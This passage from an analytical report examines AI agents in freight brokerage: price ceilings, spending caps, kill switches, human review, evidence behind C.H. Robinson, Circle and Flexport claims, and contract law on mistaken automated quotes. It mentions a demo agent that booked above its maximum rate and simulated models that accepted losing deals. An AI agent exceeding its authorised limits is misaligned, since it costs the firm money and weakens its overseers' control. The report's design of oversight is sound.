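Loadsmart's *Meet the Agent* describes a re-tendering agent that works from the shipper's routing guide, which ranks the carriers for each lane and lists their agreed rates. The agent uses waterfall tendering with a price limit. When a carrier declines a load or doesn't answer in time, the agent offers the load to the next carrier whose rate is below a set ceiling. It never uses the spot market. If it runs out of eligible carriers, it holds the load for a person.

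Suppose the first carrier's rate, which Loadsmart calls the anchor rate, is $2,000, and the shipper sets the ceiling 10% higher, at $2,200. The next three carriers charge $2,080, $2,150 and $2,300. The agent can book the carrier that charges $2,080 or the one that charges $2,150, but it will never offer the load to the one that charges $2,300. The shipper has already negotiated every rate on the list, so the agent has little discretion, which is an advantage in this job.

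The ceiling is set as a percentage above a reference rate, so it works well only if that rate is reasonable. Loadsmart's *Auto Tender Enhancements* describes a related tool that can use the lowest available rate within the shipper's limits as the reference when a lane has no contracted rate. Later offers may include spot rates. If a spot rate of $2,400 became the reference, a ceiling 10% higher would allow $2,640. The shipper might therefore also want a fixed dollar maximum.

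When the market rises, more carriers decline their contracted rates and more of the alternatives exceed a fixed price ceiling, so the agent refers the most loads to employees just when they are busiest. Loadsmart (2021) was offering ceilings that adapt to each lane's market before brokers had language-model agents. Adaptive ceilings keep freight moving, but if the same faulty market data feeds both the price and the ceiling, it will raise both, and the ceiling won't catch the error.

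A broker can combine several kinds of limit, since each one misses errors that another might catch.

| Limit | Example for the Philadelphia load | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum rate | Pay the carrier no more than $1,900 | The broker sold the load for only $1,800 |
| Minimum margin | Keep at least 10% of the sell rate | The sell rate is $2,600, so the agent can pay up to $2,340 |
| Cargo value | Refer loads worth more than $100,000 | The shipper understated the value |
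| Approved carrier list | Book only carriers that have passed screening | A thief is using an approved carrier's identity |
| Confidence threshold | Refer the email if the agent is less than 95% sure of the trailer type | The agent is confident and wrong |
| Daily exposure cap | Stop when the day's extra costs reach $1,000 | One load costs $900 too much |
| Stop control | Let a manager halt all new offers | The agent made the mistake before the manager noticed |

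The limit on cargo value matters because the price of transport is a poor guide to what a broker could lose. A thief can bid below any maximum rate, however valuable the goods. C.H. Robinson requires carriers to have at least $100,000 in cargo insurance, so that amount is a natural point at which to involve a person.

Foley & Lardner recommend limits on dollar values, volumes and routing changes, and two of their examples show why a firm needs more than one kind of limit. In the first, an agent mistakes late data for a late shipment and pays for air freight, but the original goods arrive on time. A dollar limit would probably have caught this. In the second, an agent re-routes temperature-sensitive goods around a bottleneck and through extreme temperatures, which ruin them. The new route might cost no more than the old one, so only a limit on routing changes or on where such goods may travel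 would have helped.

Confidence thresholds are easy to set too low. Suppose booking the wrong trailer costs $400, and an employee can check the email in four minutes for $2. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.5%, so the agent should refer any email to an employee when it is less than 99.5% sure. With a 95% threshold, the agent would accept an expected loss of up to $20 on an email to save $2 of an employee's time.

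This calculation assumes that the employee always spots the error and that the agent's confidence is accurate. A broker can test the agent's confidence on old emails. Of 1,000 trailer types that the agent was 99% sure about, roughly ten should be wrong. If 50 are wrong, the broker should raise the threshold or stop relying on the score.

As with the maximum rate in a negotiation, ordinary software rather than the language model should enforce all these limits when the system sends a quote or makes a booking.

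### Why a per-load limit doesn't cap the total

A limit on each load says nothing about how many loads the agent can book. The largest loss that the limit permits is:

maximum total loss = limit per load × number of loads

In a case study, Loadsmart describes a global drinks manufacturer that automatically tendered more than 5,000 loads in a few months, with a separate moving price ceiling for each lane. This at most eliminated the risk of spending too much on any one load, although Loadsmart says it "eliminated the risk of overspending".

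Suppose another shipper tenders 50 loads a day and lets its agent pay up to $100 above the anchor rate. One morning the connection to its first-choice carrier's computer system fails. Every offer times out, so the agent correctly moves to the second carrier, which charges $80 more.

| Time until somebody notices | Loads | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | $4,000 |
| One working week | 250 | $20,000 |
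| 100 working days | 5,000 | $400,000 |

No load breaks the $100 limit, so each booking looks reasonable by itself. A daily cap of $1,000 on extra costs would have stopped the agent after 12 loads, at $960. If carriers normally decline 10% of the loads, the extra cost on an ordinary day is about $400, so the cap would rarely stop the agent. A warning at $600 would reach a manager after eight loads, perhaps in time to fix the connection before the agent stopped and left 38 loads without a truck.

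The cap works only if all the agents share one running total. Suppose the total is $880 and 20 agents check it at the same moment. Each check shows room for another $80, and together the agents take the total to $2,480. To prevent this, the system should reserve the $80 before an agent makes an offer and release it if the carrier declines. A person should also have to restart the agents after they reach the cap, because if the cap resets every night, the same fault can cost $960 a day for months.

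A cap on extra costs also needs a reliable baseline, which an outdated cost forecast can't provide. A broker can also cap the number of accepted quotes, since a sudden run of them is a sign of underpricing. This second cap doesn't depend on the forecast.

### Stopping the agent

Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to insist on monitoring dashboards, a manual override and a "kill switch", and to put limits on the agents' authority in the supplier's contract. The firm also recommends logs that explain each decision. Loadsmart says customers can review its agents' logs during or after the work.

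A stop control should halt new quotes and bookings at once, but it can't undo those already made. Staff also need a list of the quotes that shippers could still accept, the calls in progress and the trucks already on their way. Without it, a manager who stops the agent may not know what the firm has promised.

When the agent is off, people also have to do its work. If employees took 20 minutes per quote, matching C.H. Robinson's October 2024 rate of 2,600 quotes a day would take about 867 hours, or 108 people working eight-hour days. The company may no longer have that many people available. Bozeman says that 11% to 14% of employees leave each year and that, because of the agents, the company has not had to replace them (Kahn, 2026, *Logistics company C.H. Robinson achieved a 45% productivity gain with AI agents*). Former quoting staff have moved to other work, such as helping customers with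 tariffs.

The longer a firm relies on its agents, the more disruptive it becomes to stop them, and a manager may hesitate to do so over a fault that looks small. It would help if managers could stop the agents for one customer, lane or type of freight at a time, or go back to last week's rules.

### Is prior approval worth the cost?

The best argument for prior approval is that a person can catch errors nobody thought to set a limit for. An employee may remember that a customer's warehouse is closed for stocktaking, or find it odd that a snack company suddenly wants a flatbed trailer.

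A company could afford to have people approve every quote. If each approval takes two minutes, 2,600 quotes a day need about 11 people, and at $30 an hour each approval costs $1. If 1% of quotes are $200 too low and shippers accept half of those, the errors also cost an average of $1 a quote. Approval would then break even if reviewers caught every error.

Delay probably costs more than the reviewers' wages. The broker in the earlier example won 40% of its quotes and made $250 on each load it won. If the wait for approval reduced its win rate to 38%, the broker would lose $5 a quote, five times what it would pay reviewers per quote. Bozeman told Kahn that customers who get fast answers are more likely to ask for quotes, though he gave no figure for the effect. The agents also work at night, when a broker that required approval would have to pay a night shift or leave customers waiting until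 morning.

Human approval is more worthwhile when a decision is expensive and less urgent. If an agent proposes spending $30,000 on air freight, a ten-minute check costs $5 in wages and is worthwhile if it has more than a one in 6,000 chance of preventing a mistake. A check is also worthwhile before an agent diverts a container or gives a carrier valuable cargo as its first load.

Reviewers also get used to approving. Each of the 11 reviewers would see about 236 quotes a day, of which two or three would be wrong. After weeks of mostly correct quotes, many would start to approve them without reading. If they caught only 30% of the errors, each approval would cost $1 and save an average of 30 cents. The firm might be worse off than with no reviewers, because managers who believe that somebody checks every quote may set looser limits.

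Reviewers need to see the shipper's original email beside the agent's quote, with the words that the agent relied on. If the screen shows only "plain trailer, 42,000 pounds, $2,100", they can't tell that the shipper asked for refrigeration. A broker can also test reviewers by adding quotes with known errors to the queue, blocking them from going out and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they miss most of them, the broker should send them fewer quotes and choose the ones where a mistake would cost the most.

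Changes to the rules should also go to a person for approval. A new surcharge or pricing strategy may affect every quote that day, and checking it for an hour takes no more staff time than approving 30 quotes one at a time.

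## What does the operating record show?

Removing a reviewer makes sense only if the agents do the job well enough without one. Most of the evidence comes from C.H. Robinson, Flexport and the software supplier HappyRobot, which all have a commercial interest in the agents' success, and much of it measures only how much work the agents do. For example, C.H. Robinson's technology chief said one agent captured 318,000 tracking updates from a single type of phone call in September 2025 (Johnson, 2025), but that figure doesn't show how many of the updates were correct.

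### C.H. Robinson's truckload analysis

In March 2026 C.H. Robinson published an analysis that measured outcomes as well as activity. It covered truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026 and two of the company's more mature agents, which enter orders and make appointments. Where AI handled these tasks, "speed to market" was 11% faster on average and up to 23% faster, and on-time pickups were 7% better on average and up to 35% better. The company doesn't define speed to market, but the term seems to mean how quickly the company can arrange a pickup and find a carrier after an order arrives.

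Some gain in speed is plausible because orders no longer wait for an employee to enter them, so the search for a truck can start earlier. A longer search might also find a more reliable carrier, which would help with punctual pickups.

But the "relationships" that the analysis found between AI and better results do not show that AI caused those results. The agents may have handled easier shipments. A weekly load of packaged food between two familiar warehouses is easier to automate, and to pick up on time, than a machine going to a building site. Agents also refer unusual cases to people, which leaves employees with a more difficult mix.

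Suppose 95% of simple loads and 80% of complicated loads leave on time, no matter who enters the order.

| Who handles the order | Simple loads | Complicated loads | On-time pickups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 70% | 30% | 90.5% |
| Employees | 30% | 70% | 84.5% |

In this example, the agents have no effect on any pickup, yet their on-time rate is 7.1% higher than the employees', almost exactly the published average.

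C.H. Robinson describes its results as statistically significant, which means that chance alone is unlikely to explain them, but differences in the type or timing of the loads still could. If the agents took on more orders as the two years went by, the AI group would contain more shipments from 2025 and the employees' group more from 2024. Any improvement in pickups over that period that had other causes would then look like an effect of AI.

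A fairer analysis would compare loads for the same customer on the same lane in the same month. C.H. Robinson may have done this, but its announcement doesn't describe any such comparison.

Most shippers can't achieve the largest improvements. On-time pickups can't exceed 100%, so a 35% improvement is possible only where fewer than about three-quarters of pickups were on time before. A shipper with 95% of its pickups already on time could gain about 5% at most.

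The analysis did not test pricing. An agent could enter the Philadelphia order in 90 seconds and get the truck there on time, and the broker could still have underpriced the load by $150.

### The 60% productivity gain

C.H. Robinson's best-known result is its productivity growth. *C.H. Robinson Extends Multi-Year Outperformance in Q2 2026 as Lean AI Transformation* (Ohlemeier, 2026), an article the company supplied, reports that productivity rose by more than 60% between the end of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026 in both North American surface transport and forwarding. Three quarters earlier, the company's internal efficiency measure was up 55%, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s AI strategy boosts 2026 financial forecast*. The surface transport division measures productivity in shipments per person.

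That ratio can rise because the company moves more freight or because it employs fewer people. A 60% gain means 37.5% fewer people if volume is unchanged, or 31% fewer if volume grows by 10%. C.H. Robinson doesn't publish exact volumes, according to FreightWaves' *First look*, but the company did report that its combined truckload and less-than-truckload (LTL) volume grew by about 3% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. If volume grew at a similar rate while productivity rose 60%, most of the gain must have come from a smaller workforce.

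Normal staff turnover could explain a reduction of that size. With 11% to 14% of employees leaving each year, three and a half years without any replacements would shrink the workforce by 34% to 41%. The company has probably made other cuts, since it expected $50 million to $75 million of restructuring charges over three years, according to Quartr's *C. H. Robinson (CHRW) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Such charges usually cover severance pay and office closures.

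Profits grew too, with adjusted operating income up 20% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026. Before restructuring costs, the operating margin rose 2.8 percentage points to 40.9% in surface transport and 4.7 points to 33.4% in forwarding. Yet StockStory's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide (NASDAQ:CHRW) Delivers Impressive Q2 CY2026* (2026) gives the whole company's operating margin as only 5.2%, about the same as a year earlier.

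The two sets of figures differ because C.H. Robinson divides operating profit by its adjusted gross profit, roughly what remains after it has paid the carriers, while StockStory divides it by total revenue. If the broker in the Philadelphia example spends $150 of its $250 gross margin on staff and overheads, its $100 profit is 40% of the gross margin but 4.8% of the $2,100 sell rate. If the carrier then charges $400 more and the broker passes on the whole increase, the same $100 profit is still 40% of the gross margin but only 4% of the sell rate. C.H. Robinson's revenue rose 19.3% in a quarter of high spot rates, so a steady 5.2% margin on revenue is consistent with the growth in profit.

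C.H. Robinson's profit continued to grow in the third quarter of 2026. dpa-AFX's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income* (2026) reports a net profit of $198.5 million, about 22% more than the $163 million in AP's *C.H. Robinson* (2025) for the same quarter a year earlier. The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson reports air freight profit growth* (2026) reports that adjusted gross profit per tonne of air freight rose 28.5%. That figure depends heavily on what airlines charge and what customers will pay, so it could rise that much even if the company's operations did not improve.

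### How much of the gain is due to AI?

The company calls its strategy "Lean AI", which combines two possible causes. Lean is a management method, developed in manufacturing, for finding and removing wasted work. A firm can use it to simplify a process, merge teams or close an office without any language model. Ohlemeier credits Lean principles, AI and disciplined execution together.

Several of C.H. Robinson's improvements began before the company introduced AI agents. It announced its quoting agent in May 2024, but FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson has weak quarter as expected, but productivity rises* was already reporting productivity gains in the third quarter of 2023. By the second quarter of 2026, the company's surface transport volume had outgrown the Cass Freight Shipment Index, a common measure of North American freight, for 13 straight quarters, starting in the second quarter of 2023.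 By the third quarter of 2025, the division's gross margins had widened for eight straight quarters, starting in late 2023.

The company-wide adjusted operating margin changed in a similar way. FreightWaves reported the 2023 and 2025 figures below, and the other two are calculated from changes it reported.

| Third quarter | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 17.9% |
| 2024 | 24.5% |
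| 2025 | 31.3% |

C.H. Robinson's margin rose by 6.6 points in the first year of the recovery, when the quoting agent was public for less than five months, and by 6.8 points in the second. If agents were the main cause, the second year's gain would probably have been much larger than the first's. But the agents may have replaced gains from easier cuts that had run out. The margin in 2025 was still slightly below its 2022 level, though the freight market was much weaker.

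The forwarding division is a rough comparison group. It had also raised its productivity by more than 60% by mid-2026, although C.H. Robinson didn't announce its quoting agents until October and had automated very few booking requests before then. Forwarding may have used other agents, and the new ones were probably running for some time before the announcement. Even so, the similar gain in a division with far less automation weakens the case that agents drove the gain in trucking.

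Another approach is to add up the hours saved. In late 2024 the quoting agent was doing the work of about 108 employees, and the 350 hours a day that C.H. Robinson says its missed-pickup agent saves equal the work of another 44. According to Quartr's summary, the company expected personnel costs of $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion in 2025, enough for about 13,500 people at an assumed $100,000 each. If productivity had stayed at its 2022 level, the same freight would have required about 8,100 more people. The two agents account for less than 2% of that saving in staff.

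The company hasn't published the hours saved by most of its hundreds of other agents. Saving five minutes on each of its 37 million yearly shipments would free about 1,700 people, or a fifth of the total. That seems achievable for agents that enter orders, make appointments and track trucks. The public figures are therefore consistent with agents contributing anything from a small amount to a substantial one.

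The starting date also matters, because C.H. Robinson measures its productivity gains from the end of 2022, when the freight market began to shrink. According to Bozeman, the Cass index had fallen year on year for 15 consecutive quarters by mid-2026. A company that enters a slump with too many employees can raise its shipments per person by letting some of them go. It is more impressive that the division's volume rose by 3% in the third quarter of 2025 while the index fell by 7.2%, but lower prices, as well as faster quotes, could have won that business from rivals.

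The most useful evidence about pricing is that C.H. Robinson maintained its adjusted gross profit per truckload in the second quarter of 2026 while spot rates rose sharply. A broker that sells at contract rates and buys at spot rates would normally lose money in such a market. If the pricing engine had been badly out of date, or the quoting agent had often misread emails, the average would probably have fallen. But an average can stay the same despite costly mistakes, for example if one load in ten loses an extra $90 and the other nine each earn an extra $10.

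Later comparisons will be harder because C.H. Robinson agreed in October 2026 to buy RXO, another large broker, for $5.8 billion (Fisher, 2026, *C.H. Robinson’s $5.8B RXO acquisition aims to lead freight consolidation*). Quartr lists about $300 million of targeted savings from the deal. Once RXO's employees and shipments enter the accounts, a rise in shipments per person could come from merging two sales teams rather than from the agents. Measuring the agents' effect will require separate figures for C.H. Robinson's existing business.

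### Circle Logistics

HappyRobot supplies AI agents to Circle Logistics, a fast-growing American broker. Becker, writing for HappyRobot, reports that Circle books 18% of its freight "with zero human touch" and has 10% higher margins "from consistent negotiation patterns". Becker also claims that the agents cut manual calls by 80% to 100% wherever Circle uses them and return more than five times their cost.

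At a zero-touch rate of 18%, somebody at Circle still works on more than four loads in five. The rate can be this low even though the agents were designed to handle "the 99% of common interactions", because a single load can involve many interactions. If booking a load takes ten exchanges and the agent has a 90% chance of handling each one, it will get through all ten without help only 35% of the time. At 84%, it would do so about 18% of the time. Agents can therefore do a lot of useful work on loads that still need a person.

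A zero-touch booking can also be a bad one. If an agent hires a thief who has stolen a carrier's identity, and no employee intervenes, the load still counts towards the 18%.

The 10% increase is harder to interpret because Becker doesn't say what margins were before, which months the comparison covers or which loads it includes. It is presumably a relative increase, since adding ten percentage points to a 13% margin would be extraordinary. At Triumph's median of $165 a load, a relative increase would add $16.50. If it applies only to the zero-touch loads, and they earn typical margins, Circle's total gross margin would rise by 1.8%.

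Without a comparison group, it is also hard to rule out the market as the cause. Brokers' margins on contract freight improve when trucks get cheaper, with or without an agent. Circle could have compared agent-booked loads with similar loads that employees booked in the same weeks, but Becker doesn't mention such a comparison. Consistent negotiation could plausibly save money, since some employees bargain much harder than others. But in Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, strategies that saved more per deal tended to close fewer deals, so reports of a higher margin on booked loads should also include how many carriers hung up.

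Becker says the automation has created jobs at Circle. HappyRobot's *200,000 Calls. Zero Extra Headcount. How Circle Logistics Scaled Carrier Sales* says it has "redefined" them, and its title rules out extra staff. Circle may have hired people in one department and not in another, but confirming that would require staff numbers.

Case studies also tend to come from the most successful customers. Suppose a supplier pilots its agent at 20 brokers and the agent has no effect on margins, but market swings typically move each broker's margin by about 5% up or down. On average, the best of the 20 would still show an improvement of about 9%. If the supplier published only that result, readers would see a figure close to Circle's. Circle's result may well be real, but one selected case isn't enough to predict what another customer would get.

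HappyRobot has good reason to select favorable results. According to Johnson (2026), in *Digital unicorn*, the company raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of at least $1 billion and said its revenue had grown fivefold since its previous funding round. Johnson describes a cycle in which suppliers constantly urge logistics companies to join pilots and then to pay for narrow uses. The revenue growth is some evidence that customers find the agents useful, but Convoy also reached a billion-dollar valuation before it went out of business.

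### Flexport's 40% and 0.2%

Foley & Lardner's claim that AI agents autonomously manage about 40% of Flexport's forwarding operations also appears in *Agentic AI in Supply Chain*, a blog post by CallSphere, which sells AI voice agents. The post attributes the figure to a March 2026 announcement by Flexport and says the share was 8% in January 2025. But it gives no title for the announcement and lists nothing under its "Sources" heading. Tracing the law firm's figure therefore leads to a software vendor's unsupported statement, and the two mentions don't confirm each other if one copied the other or both used the same source.

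The 40% figure would be hard to interpret even with Flexport's own statement. If each shipment takes 20 steps and agents handle eight of them, they perform 40% of the work without completing a single shipment alone. If they instead handle 40% of shipments from start to finish, they are much more autonomous.

CallSphere claims that during storms in the South China Sea in February 2026, an agent rerouted 2,300 containers without human intervention and cut delays by an average of four days compared with shipments that people managed. This would be strong evidence that agents can change routes well if Flexport or its customers confirmed it. Even then, the comparison would depend on which containers people managed, since they might have taken the ones with no good alternative route.

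Flexport's chief executive, Ryan Petersen, says the company has reduced its error rate on US customs filings to 0.2%, according to Food Logistics' *Flexport’s New AI Agents to Automate Tariff Refunds*. Flexport first tried its customs-auditing agent on its own entries. Petersen estimates that this rate is ten times better than any other broker's, which implies that the best competitor gets about 2% of filings wrong. He bases the estimate on what Flexport knows of its competitors, not on a published comparison.

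The 0.2% also depends on who looks for the errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 draft entries contain a mistake and the auditing agent finds 80. The company corrects those 80 and files the other 20 uncorrected, which gives an error rate of 0.2%. But the agent can't count the 20 it missed, so somebody else has to check a sample of the filed entries. If Flexport relied on the agent's own count, the true rate could be higher than 0.2%. The definition of an error matters too, because a misspelled street name and a wrong tariff code have different consequences.

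This figure is about customs paperwork, so it doesn't support the 40% claim or show how well Flexport's software prices freight or chooses routes.

### Actual incidents and hypothetical ones

Freight errors rarely become public, which makes success rates harder to judge. A broker that loses $150 because its agent misread an email will usually pay the carrier and take no further action. It may not know that the agent was at fault, since more than one load in ten loses money anyway. When a company ends a disappointing pilot, both it and the supplier have little reason to announce it.

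Discussions of the risks therefore mix real events with tests and invented examples. The cases so far differ greatly in what they show about agents.

| Case | Type of evidence | Relevance to agent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy's closure in 2023 | Actual business failure | Convoy automated pricing and matching, but its closure doesn't show that the software made bad decisions |
| $725 million of cargo theft in 2025 | Actual losses | The figures don't separate bookings by software from bookings by people |
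| HappyRobot's booking system accepted a load above the maximum rate | Fault in a demonstration | A real weakness, which the developers blocked with a separate program |
| Language models lowered their own offers or agreed to losing contracts | Simulation | Shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does in freight |
| An agent pays for unnecessary air freight or ruins temperature-sensitive goods | Foley & Lardner's hypothetical examples | Useful for designing limits, but no evidence of frequency |

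The examples of a missing refrigeration charge and a failed carrier connection are also hypothetical. They show how a small fault can spread, which risk managers should prepare for, but they provide no basis for estimating how often agents fail.

Industry reporters are more independent than suppliers, but their accounts are less exact. In October 2025 Johnson found confusion and some scepticism about whether agents could transform logistics work. Most professionals believed they were already using agents or dealing with them without seeing them, but they hadn't yet noticed a change in how they worked. That was more than a year ago. Language models and agent products have since improved, and several of the large deployments that C.H. Robinson now describes were new or hadn't begun at the time.

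### What a sound evaluation would measure

A broker that wants to know whether its quoting agent works should start with the money it loses to mistakes. Dividing by the number of quotes makes the figure comparable between a large firm and a small one:

loss per thousand quotes = 1,000 × cost of pricing errors ÷ number of quotes

In the refrigeration example, the agent sent 2,600 quotes a day and its mistakes cost $13,000, or $5,000 per thousand quotes. At the expected profit of $100 a quote in the earlier example, the broker would earn $100,000 per thousand quotes before these errors. The errors would therefore cost 5% of that profit, which is serious but not ruinous.

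A load can lose money without an error by the agent, such as when diesel jumps after the quote goes out, so the cost of errors shouldn't include every losing load. To find the errors, staff can recalculate the price of each losing load from the shipper's original email and the market data available at the time. If the new price is higher than the one the agent sent, the agent or one of its rules made a mistake. If the two prices match, the loss came from the market or from the engine's forecast, and the broker should check the forecast separately against the rates it actually paid.

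This measure misses quotes that were too high. A shipper who receives one gives the load to someone else, so no loss appears in the accounts. The broker should also check a random sample of the quotes that shippers rejected.

Each of the other common measures has a weakness of its own.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of the agent's decisions that employees change | A low rate may mean that the agent is accurate or that nobody is checking |
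| Cargo claims | Claims for loss and damage per thousand loads, and their cost | Claims can arrive months later, so recent loads look better than they are |
| Carrier safety | Violations and crashes among the carriers the agent hires | Crashes are rare, and small carriers have few inspections |
| Zero-touch rate | Share of loads booked with no employee involved | Bad bookings count as much as good ones |
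| Service | On-time pickups and deliveries | Easier loads make the agent look better |

A broker should look at these measures together. An agent could improve its margin by hiring cheaper, less safe carriers, and the loss per thousand quotes would stay low until one of those carriers crashed.

The broker can't tell from any of these measures whether the agent caused an improvement. To find out, it needs to randomly assign orders the agent can handle to either the agent or employees, for instance by sending a randomly chosen tenth of them to employees. Both groups would then get about the same mix of simple and complicated loads, which avoids the problem in C.H. Robinson's analysis.

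The broker must also count each load in its original group, even if the agent refers it to an employee. Otherwise, difficult loads that the agent hands over would count toward the employees' results, and the comparison would favor the agent even though the loads were assigned at random.

When both groups take their rates from the same pricing engine, the comparison tests how well the agent reads emails and answers customers. It doesn't test the engine, whose rates could be equally wrong for both groups. To compare two pricing strategies, the broker should randomly assign each customer to one of them, because a shipper who received two prices for the same load would take the lower one.

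The number of loads a test needs depends on what it measures. Triumph's figures suggest that the margin on a single load typically varies by about $150 around the median. Assuming $200 to be safe, a broker would need about 2,300 loads in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement in margin, which is $16.50 a load. FreightWaves' representative mid-sized broker handles 15,700 loads a year and could finish the test in under four months, so a firm like Circle could check HappyRobot's margin claim itself.

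Smaller effects take longer to detect. Detecting a rise in on-time pickups from 90% to 91% would require about 14,000 loads in each group. The mid-sized broker would need nearly two years to handle enough loads for both groups, while C.H. Robinson would probably need no more than a few days. Differences in safety are even harder to detect. If one load in 100,000 ended in a serious crash, the mid-sized broker would expect one such crash about every six years, so it could never compare crash rates by itself. It would have to rely on inspection records or pool its results with other brokers.

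Before letting an agent send live quotes, a broker can have it prepare quotes in the background while employees keep answering customers. Comparing its quotes with theirs costs little and exposes misread emails before they do any damage. But because customers never see the agent's quotes, this test can't show whether faster replies win more loads, which is the main commercial argument for using the agent.

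## Is a firm bound by a price its agent got wrong?

Even a well-tested agent will occasionally send a wrong price, and the broker may not notice until the shipper has accepted it. Suppose the pricing engine returns $2,140 for the Philadelphia load, but the agent swaps two digits and emails a quote of $1,240. The shipper replies "Book it", and the cheapest suitable truck costs $1,950. If the broker honours the quote, it loses $710.

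Refusing to honor the quote could cost the firm even more. If the quote is binding and the shipper has to pay another broker $2,140, the usual measure of damages is the $900 difference between the two prices.

| What happens | Broker's result |
|---|---|
| It honours the $1,240 quote | −$710 |
| It refuses, but a court holds it to the quote | −$900 |
| It refuses, and the law lets it escape | $0 |
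| The shipper agrees to pay the cost of the truck | $0 |
| The shipper agrees to pay the intended price | +$190 |

Ignoring legal costs and goodwill, refusing has the better expected outcome for the broker if its chance of winning is above about 21%. If the dispute also costs $300 in staff time and legal advice, the threshold rises to 54%. Most disputes over a single load are therefore probably settled by phone, but the legal position affects what each side can ask for.

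### Was the quote an offer?

An offer is a proposal that the other side can turn into a contract by agreeing to it. "$1,240 all in, pickup Thursday, reply to book" looks like an offer. "That lane is running at around $1,240, subject to available trucks" probably isn't one, because the broker hasn't committed to anything.

A quote can be an offer even if software wrote it. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) recounts an English case about insurers that set their criteria in advance and let software calculate quotes for customers. The English court held that the insurers were bound by the resulting policies even before they knew about them. A freight broker that sets a pricing strategy and lets an agent email the quotes is in much the same position.

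If the $1,240 email was only an invitation to do business, the shipper's "Book it" is the offer, and there is no contract until the broker accepts. This gives the broker a second chance to catch the mistake, but only if a person or a system checks the price before accepting. If another agent automatically accepts the order at $1,240, the broker has a contract anyway.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

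A broker can be bound by a quote that no employee saw. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which their conduct can show. A shipper that asks for quotes by email has surely agreed.

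Section 14 of the Act allows a contract to form between two "electronic agents", or between an electronic agent and a person, even if nobody reviewed what the software did. An electronic agent is any program that a party uses to start or answer transactions without human review. According to the drafters' comments, the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters also foresaw in 1999 that software might learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

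Section 10, which deals with errors, helps the broker much less than it helps some of its customers. Its most generous rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from what they received. A broker can't use this rule when its own software made the mistake. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws calls that a "system error" and leaves it to other rules.

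The rule could even work against the broker, because a self-employed shipper who types 4,200 pounds instead of 42,000 may be able to cancel the booking. Whether a company can cancel over an employee's same mistake is less clear, since the Act uses "individual" here and "person" in provisions that also cover companies. A broker can largely avoid the problem by having its agent repeat the weight, trailer type and price and ask for confirmation before booking.

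Another part of section 10 does apply to businesses, but only if both sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows the procedure, and the other would have found the error by following it too, the side that followed it can avoid the effect of the mistake. Suppose the broker and shipper agree that every quote will include both a total and a rate per mile, and that the shipper will check one against the other. The agent sends a total of $1,240 with a rate of $1.91 a mile, which over 1,120 miles should come to about $2,140. If the shipper skips the check, the broker has a good argument for escaping the contract.

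Without such a procedure, section 10 leaves the matter to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

### What should the shipper have noticed?

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law on which section 10 draws. Under its rules, a party can usually escape a contract because of its own mistake if:

- the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract and made the deal materially worse for that party;
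- that party had not taken on the risk of the mistake; and
- the other side had reason to know of the mistake or caused it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

A loss of $710 is material to a broker that hoped to make $190, but probably too small to make enforcement unconscionable between two businesses. The case therefore depends mainly on what the shipper had reason to know.

The broker would point out that $1,240 is 42% below the intended price and works out to $1.11 a mile. Even in the weak market of November 2025, U.S. Bank's average spot rate was $1.65 a mile. A manager who buys transport on this lane every week and has just received three other quotes of around $2,100 would have good reason to suspect a mistake.

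A shipper can have good reasons for not recognizing a low quote as a mistake. Brokers sometimes quote low to win a new customer. Pricing software also makes unusual prices more common because it can change a broker's strategy many times a day. A shipper used to such changes might reasonably think the software had lowered the price to fill a truck. A small firm that ships one load a year may not know what the trip should cost.

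If the broker's log shows that the engine returned $2,140 and that, seconds later, the agent sent $1,240, that is strong evidence of a mistake, but not of what the shipper knew. To prove the shipper's knowledge, the broker needs the other quotes the shipper received, the shipper's past prices on the lane or an internal email in which its staff discussed the low price.

A careless broker may still be able to escape the contract. The dissenting judge in *Quoine* cited a New York decision that a party's negligence doesn't matter if the other side hasn't materially changed its position and no third party's rights are at stake. The broker should therefore report the mistake quickly, before the shipper turns down other trucks or promises its own customer a delivered price based on the quote.

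The same rules lead to different results for other errors on the Philadelphia load.

| Error | What the shipper sees | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends $1,240 instead of $2,140 | A price 42% too low | The broker can escape if the shipper knows the market |
| The agent sends $1,940 instead of $2,140 | A price 9% too low | The broker must honour it |
| The agent overlooks a request for refrigeration and quotes $200 too little | A plausible price | The broker must honour it, unless the quote specified a plain trailer |
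| The engine uses last month's market data | A plausible price | The broker must honour it, because it misjudged the market |

The law of mistake therefore helps most with errors that a simple price limit would also have caught, and does little about small errors that an agent repeats all day. In the earlier example of a missing refrigeration charge, shippers accepted 65 quotes a day, none of which would have looked absurd to them. Even if the prices had looked suspicious, the broker would have had to show what each shipper had reason to know. If the broker had found the fault but left the agent running, a court might well have decided that the broker had accepted the risk.

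### What if software accepts the quote?

A shipper's software might accept the lowest quote automatically, so no manager would see the $1,240. *Quoine* is the leading case on what a party "knows" when its software makes the contract.

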